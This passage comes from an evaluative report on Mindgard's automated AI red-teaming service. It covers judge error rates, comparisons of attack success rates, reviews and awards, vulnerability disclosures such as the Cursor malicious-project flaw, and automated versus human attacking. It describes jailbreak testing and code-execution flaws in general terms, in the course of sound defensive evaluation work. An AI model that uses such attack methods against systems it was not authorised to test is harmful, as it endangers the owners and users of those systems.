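To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because uncorrected rates are generally biased. It also notes that reports usually omit any measure of uncertainty, and proposes confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test and the human-labelled sample.

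When violations are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false-flag rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the judge wrongly flagged 6% of harmless responses instead of 5%, the same overall flag rate of 6.7% would imply a true violation rate of only 0.8%. A small labelled sample can't distinguish 5% from 6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable with small samples. In its tests on biology questions, diagnostic checks could reveal that a comparison was unreliable but could not fully correct it when the judge was poor.

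Those studies deal with judges in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges used to test resistance to attacks, which is much closer to Mindgard's case. It compared their verdicts with human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of a model with an attack. It scored each judge with a standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen harmful response as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

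The judges scored consistently low across different attacks. The researchers also compared individual judges' scores with human ratings of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found no consistent connection. One reason they give is that attacks can produce distorted text, unlike the responses developers usually use to check a judge.

The study is a serious warning for anyone who relies on a single judge, but it doesn't give an error rate for Mindgard. The company combines several classification methods, and its judge may be better than those in the study. It publishes no error rates alongside its warning about accuracy, so a customer would have to label a sample of its own results to estimate them. The sample would need to include cleared events, because flagged ones alone can't show how many attacks the service missed.

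### When two scores can be compared

The share of flagged events is a form of attack success rate, the usual measure in AI red teaming. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in this rate often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They argue that many such conclusions are based on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. They draw on statistics and social science measurement theory, and use jailbreaks as their main example.

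Two testers could report different success rates for the same chatbot because they count successes differently. Suppose each makes ten attempts with the prompt that reveals the discount rule one time in ten. A tester who counts successful attempts will expect a rate of 10%, while one who counts the prompt as successful if it works at least once will probably record 100%. A retailer with a Mindgard score of 20% therefore can't conclude that it is safer than a bank with a score of 30% unless the two tests used comparable prompts, techniques, repeats and policies.

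Even if the absolute score is wrong, comparing a chatbot with its own earlier version should still reveal a regression, because the same mistakes affect both runs. If s and f stay the same, the equation above shows that the reported rate changes by (s − f) times the change in the true rate. For the judge in the illustration, a rise in true violations from 2% to 6% would raise the reported rate from 6.7% to 10.1%. Both reported rates are too high, but they correctly show an increase. This works for any judge that is more likely to flag a violation than a harmless response, provided that the runs are large enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

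The changes that make a retest necessary can also change the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a judge validated on one model's responses can do worse on another model or defence. Suppose the retailer's friendlier system prompt leads to longer refusals, and the judge now wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses instead of 5%. The reported rate would rise from 6.7% to 11.6% with no increase in violations. Missed violations are worse, because a new model could break the rules in ways the judge fails to recognise, and the reported rate would fall.

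The test can change too. Mindgard's GitHub template installs the latest client on every run, which the company promotes as a way for customers to get new attacks immediately. A rise in flagged events may therefore come from a better attack rather than a worse chatbot. Keeping the client at one version might not solve this, since Mindgard's hosted service devises and assesses the attacks. Mindgard also says it continually improves its classification, so a graph of past results may combine changes in the chatbot, the attacks and the classifier.

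The retailer can remove much of this confusion by testing the old and new versions of its chatbot at the same time, with the same settings, and having someone label a sample of responses from each. This takes twice as many requests as testing the new version alone, but a baseline from three months ago is a poor substitute for testing both together.

It takes less work to save the attacks that have succeeded before and repeat them after every change. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and evaluating agents, recommends this in the documentation for its red-teaming tool, but cautions that a clean run is "not a safety certificate". Results from the saved attacks are easier to compare than results from a whole library that keeps changing, and a person can read every response. The retailer should still set the client to send each saved attack many times, because a single clean reply proves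 little.

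## What outside assessments establish

An independent tester could measure how well Mindgard's software works by planting known weaknesses in a chatbot, running the software against it, and counting hits, misses and false alarms. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Outsiders have listed the product, reviewed it, given it awards and written about the company's prospects. Software makers have also confirmed flaws that Mindgard found in their products. Those confirmations are much better evidence, but they are mostly evidence about Mindgard's researchers rather than its software.

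### Listings, reviews and awards

A directory entry shows little more than that a product exists. Like OWASP's directory, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* disclaims any endorsement of the tools it lists, and the OECD has not vetted them. The OECD invites users to describe how they have used each tool, but nobody has done so for Mindgard.

Gartner's *Mindgard Platform* (2026) has four user reviews, written between March and June 2026, which average 3.5 out of 5. Gartner's *Mindgard Platform Alternatives* gives higher averages for larger rivals, including 4.3 from 26 ratings for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and 4.4 from 14 for Zscaler AI Red Teaming. The gap means little because Mindgard has so few reviews. Its average was 3.7 when it had three, and a single five-star review would now raise it to 3.8.

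The reviewers' comments are more useful than their average rating. One found the setup "very difficult and very time-consuming", although Mindgard advertises setup in under five minutes. Another praised the product for protecting against malware and ransomware, but the software attacks AI systems to test them, so that reviewer may have misunderstood it. None of the four reviewers said how many weaknesses the software found or how many of its flags were wrong.

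The most substantial assessment is a report on the company by 451 Research, part of S&P Global Market Intelligence, which Mindgard summarises in *Continuous AI Red Teaming* (2025). Mindgard distributes the report and does not say whether it paid for it. The summary covers the market, the competitors and Mindgard's approach, but gives no test results. Mindgard says the report positions the company as a leader, but the passages it quotes are more guarded. The analysts write that Mindgard "must continuously sharpen and adjust its focus". They also write that checking for harms such as jailbreaks and bias still needs human interpretation, which is a reason for customers to read the platform's flags themselves.

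Mindgard also promotes its place in a Gartner report from January 2026. According to its title, the report covers "top-funded startups", so inclusion mostly shows that investors have backed the company.

Mindgard's awards are based on judges' opinions. Lancaster University announced in 2024 that a panel of security experts had chosen Mindgard from 14 finalists as the UK's most innovative small or medium-sized cyber security company. The finalists exhibited their products to the audience, and the university reports no scores or tests. Mindgard also lists two wins at the SC Awards Europe in 2025, for best AI solution and best new company.

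Mindgard says a 2026 comparison by Synack, a security-testing company, named Mindgard best for continuous automated AI red teaming, but it mentions no measurements behind that verdict. According to Mindgard's summary, 451 Research had suggested Synack as a possible partner for Mindgard, so a buyer may want to ask whether the two companies do business together.

### From "months to minutes" to "weeks to hours"

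In January 2025 Mindgard (2025) announced that its product "reduces testing times from months to minutes". A year later the company was claiming a reduction from weeks to hours, which it still advertises. For example, going from two months to half an hour would be a nearly 3,000-fold improvement, while going from two weeks to eight hours would be 42-fold. Mindgard has not explained the change or given a baseline for either figure.

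The later claim appears in a Mindgard customer case, *Protecting Enterprise-Scale AI Systems with Continuous, Attacker-Aligned Testing* (2026). The customer is an unnamed insurance brokerage in the US Midwest that uses nine text-based models. Mindgard writes that work that took weeks by hand now takes hours.

Mindgard does not say how many weeks or hours, how many people did the manual work, or what they tested. If the manual team spent three weeks studying how an attacker could misuse the tools connected to each model, and the software spent three hours sending a standard set of prompts, the two times would measure different work. Mindgard also doesn't say whether the hours include reading the results. In the earlier illustration, the judge flagged 670 of 10,000 responses, which would take a person about 22 hours to review at two minutes each.

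Mindgard describes the outcome as "measurable risk reduction" but reports no measurement of risk or count of the weaknesses it found. The customer also installed Mindgard's runtime protection, so even a fall in successful attacks would not show how much the testing contributed. Mindgard also says that manual testing would have missed some of the weaknesses, but it could know this only if competent testers had looked for them.

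Automated testing probably saves some time, since software can send a thousand messages and sort the replies faster than a person can. The time saved should be greatest when a customer repeats a test it has already set up, and smaller in a first assessment, where someone has to understand the business and decide what would count as harm.

### Flaws in other companies' products

Mindgard also looks for vulnerabilities in widely used AI software and reports them to the vendors. Mindgard's *Disclosures* counts 156 reports to 24 vendors, who accepted 132 and have patched 98. Mindgard keeps this count itself, but the vendors decide which reports to accept and patch, and they have no reason to flatter Mindgard. The accepted and patched reports are therefore good evidence that Mindgard can find real flaws.

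The listed flaws are weaker evidence about the product a retailer would buy to test its chatbot. Many are conventional programming errors in software that runs or stores AI models, such as memory errors in NVIDIA's and Microsoft's tools. Testers normally find such errors by examining or running the code, and would be unlikely to find them by sending persuasive messages to a chatbot.

The best-documented case concerns Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. On Windows, Cursor looked for a helper program in several places, including the project folder the user had just opened. Anyone who published a project could therefore include a malicious substitute, and Cursor would run it without asking. Security specialists call this an untrusted search path. No AI model was involved, and similar flaws in other developer tools go back years.

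VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it a high severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and credits Mindgard with finding it. The reporting went badly, as the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* shows:

- **15 December 2025:** Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it to Cursor's security address.
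- **15 January 2026:** Cursor's head of security replies that an automated invitation to its bug bounty programme, run by the company HackerOne, had failed. Mindgard submits the report again there.
- **16 January:** HackerOne's programme closes the report as out of scope, then reopens it after Mindgard objects and HackerOne reproduces the flaw.
- **20 January:** HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report.
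- **February to April:** Mindgard repeatedly asks for updates and gets no answer from Cursor.
- **1 June:** Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish.
- **14 July:** Mindgard publishes the full details.

Researchers usually prefer to wait for a fix, because publishing earlier also informs attackers. Mindgard argued that after seven months its silence no longer protected anyone, and that users needed the details to take precautions. It had given six weeks' notice, and it published temporary protections along with the flaw. After months without an answer, Cursor responded publicly the day after publication, which supports the decision to publish.

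Mindgard should have tested the current version of Cursor before publication. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that the newest version Mindgard had checked was 3.2.16, on 30 April. Cursor had reached 3.11 by publication, so Mindgard did not know whether users of the current version were still at risk.

*Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed the flaw shortly before Mindgard published, but Cursor's own account makes a later date more likely. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) originally mentioned no fix and defended the company's decision that the report was out of scope. In an August update, Cursor announced that the editor no longer looks for the helper program in the open folder and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor did not say exactly when it made the change.

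In that first statement, Cursor argued that customers share responsibility for security because they choose which projects to open. It pointed to an optional restricted mode for untrusted folders and admitted that it had not kept Mindgard informed. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that the restricted mode is off by default and disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It also argued that developers routinely open unfamiliar projects to inspect them and don't expect that to run anything.

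Mindgard had the better argument. A company's right to decide which reports earn a bounty doesn't settle whether its software is safe, and Cursor eventually made essentially the repair that Mindgard had recommended. Another security firm, Cymulate, found the same kind of flaw in coding tools from GitHub, Google and OpenAI, according to The Hacker News's account of research Cymulate published in June. GitHub and Google accepted the reports but had not released fixes by then, and OpenAI rejected the one it received.

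### Who found the flaws, people or software?

Mindgard's account of the Cursor flaw does not credit its platform with the discovery. The account was written by Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, who previously ran the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers. The case is therefore strong evidence of the expertise Mindgard employs, but it provides almost no evidence about the company's automated tests of chatbots.

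Mindgard gives its software more credit in two earlier cases. It writes in *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure* that "the Mindgard solution" identified two flaws in Zed, another code editor. Both let a malicious project run commands on a developer's computer. One involved settings for AI tools, and Mindgard acknowledges that the other was unrelated to AI. Zed's developers replied promptly and released a fix on 17 December 2025, about a month after Mindgard reported the flaws.

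The other case is Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A malicious project could leave behind code that ran every time the editor started, even after the user had reinstalled it. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* attributes the flaw's discovery, within 24 hours of the product's launch, to "our team leveraging Mindgard technology".

AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, names Portnoy and Mindgard as the finders in both its Antigravity entry (2026) and its entry for one of the Zed flaws (2026). This doesn't contradict Mindgard's account, since vulnerability reports normally credit people and organisations, whatever tools they used. But "leveraging" could mean that the software found the flaw and Portnoy confirmed it, or that Portnoy found it with some help from the software.

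In a March 2026 press release, Mindgard says its platform identified more than 80 publicly reported vulnerabilities in the previous 90 days, in products including Antigravity, and doesn't mention any human involvement. Mindgard had reported the Antigravity flaw described above on 19 November, more than 90 days earlier, so either the count includes another Antigravity flaw or the stated period is wrong.

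Mindgard could settle the question by publishing what the software reported before anyone investigated, how many of those reports were false, and how long people spent turning the rest into confirmed findings. Vendors can publish more detail than a single total. Anthropic's ledger of reported flaws, for example, separates those that were independently checked before disclosure from those that went to maintainers without an independent check.

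### What a measured error rate looks like

Tencent's Zhuque Lab has published false-positive rates for its open-source scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. Among other jobs, the scanner uses a language model to judge whether skills look malicious. Skills are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-Infra-Guard* that the lab checked these judgments against a public set of 5,520 human-labelled samples. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on which model the scanner used.

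A customer who scanned 1,000 harmless skills would get about 12 false alarms with the best model and 187 with the worst. The higher rate means that the scanner flags nearly one harmless skill in five. Zorz mistakenly interprets it as meaning that nearly one flag in five is wrong, but most of the flags could be wrong if malicious skills are rare.

These figures can't be used to estimate Mindgard's performance, because Mindgard judges a running system's replies, whereas this part of AI-Infra-Guard inspects files. The lab also scored its own tool, and Zorz doesn't report how often it missed malicious skills. Even so, outsiders can use the public samples to check the result, and the roughly fifteenfold range shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. Mindgard could publish the same kind of figure for its own classifier, along with a miss rate.

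Researchers have found similar problems in other tools. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four free tools that attack language models (Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval) and found significant reliability problems in how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. The study did not include Mindgard, so it shows that the problem is common in this kind of software but not how well Mindgard handles it.

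### Automated and human attackers

The main arguments for automation are coverage, repetition and cost. A person won't happily send the same message dozens of times to catch an occasional leak, or repeat a thousand tests after every change to a system prompt. The usual objection is that automated tests find the kinds of failure their designers anticipated but miss those that are new or specific to the business.

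*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by Crucible, a practice site for attacking AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. Automation did best on challenges that rewarded systematic searching. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were about five times faster than successful automated ones.

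The comparison probably makes automation look more effective than it is. Users chose their own approach, and those able to write attack software may have been more skilled. Crucible's challenges also have definite solutions, so software can detect when an attack has succeeded, whereas a retailer's chatbot gives no such signal when it makes an improper promise. The study compared users' methods on one site and did not test Mindgard or any other commercial product.

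In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team recommends automation for covering more of the possible risks. Microsoft built PyRIT, one of the four tools in the scanner comparison, for that purpose. But the team insists that people remain essential, because judging some responses takes specialist knowledge, familiarity with a culture or an understanding of how a distressed user might feel. In one of the team's cases, the weakness in an AI video application was an outdated conventional component. The Cursor flaw likewise had nothing to do with a model.

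This paper is an experienced team's account of its own practice, with no control group, and it does not evaluate Mindgard. It is still relevant because it describes work on real applications, where testers have to decide what to look for. Both papers also predate the current generation of agents, which can plan and adapt much better than the attack software of early 2025, so people's advantage over software in creative attacks may have shrunk.

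Mindgard accepts much of the objection. It offers automated testing for repeated coverage and recommends its human experts for "novel or highly specific risks". The retailer would therefore pay a person to work out how someone might cheat the refund system, then use software to repeat the resulting attacks after every change.

The retailer can't determine from any of this whether to choose Mindgard over a competitor. Zeltser advises buyers to try a few products in their own environment, since similar products differ more in operation than in demonstrations. The retailer could make a copy of its chatbot and plant ten weaknesses without telling the vendors, such as a refund tool that doesn't check whether an order exists or a discount rule in the system prompt. It could then give Mindgard, a rival product and a human tester the same amount of time, and count the weaknesses each found, the false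 alarms, and the hours its own staff spent on setup and review. With only ten weaknesses, a score of seven against six would not be a meaningful difference, but eight against two would be hard to attribute to luck.
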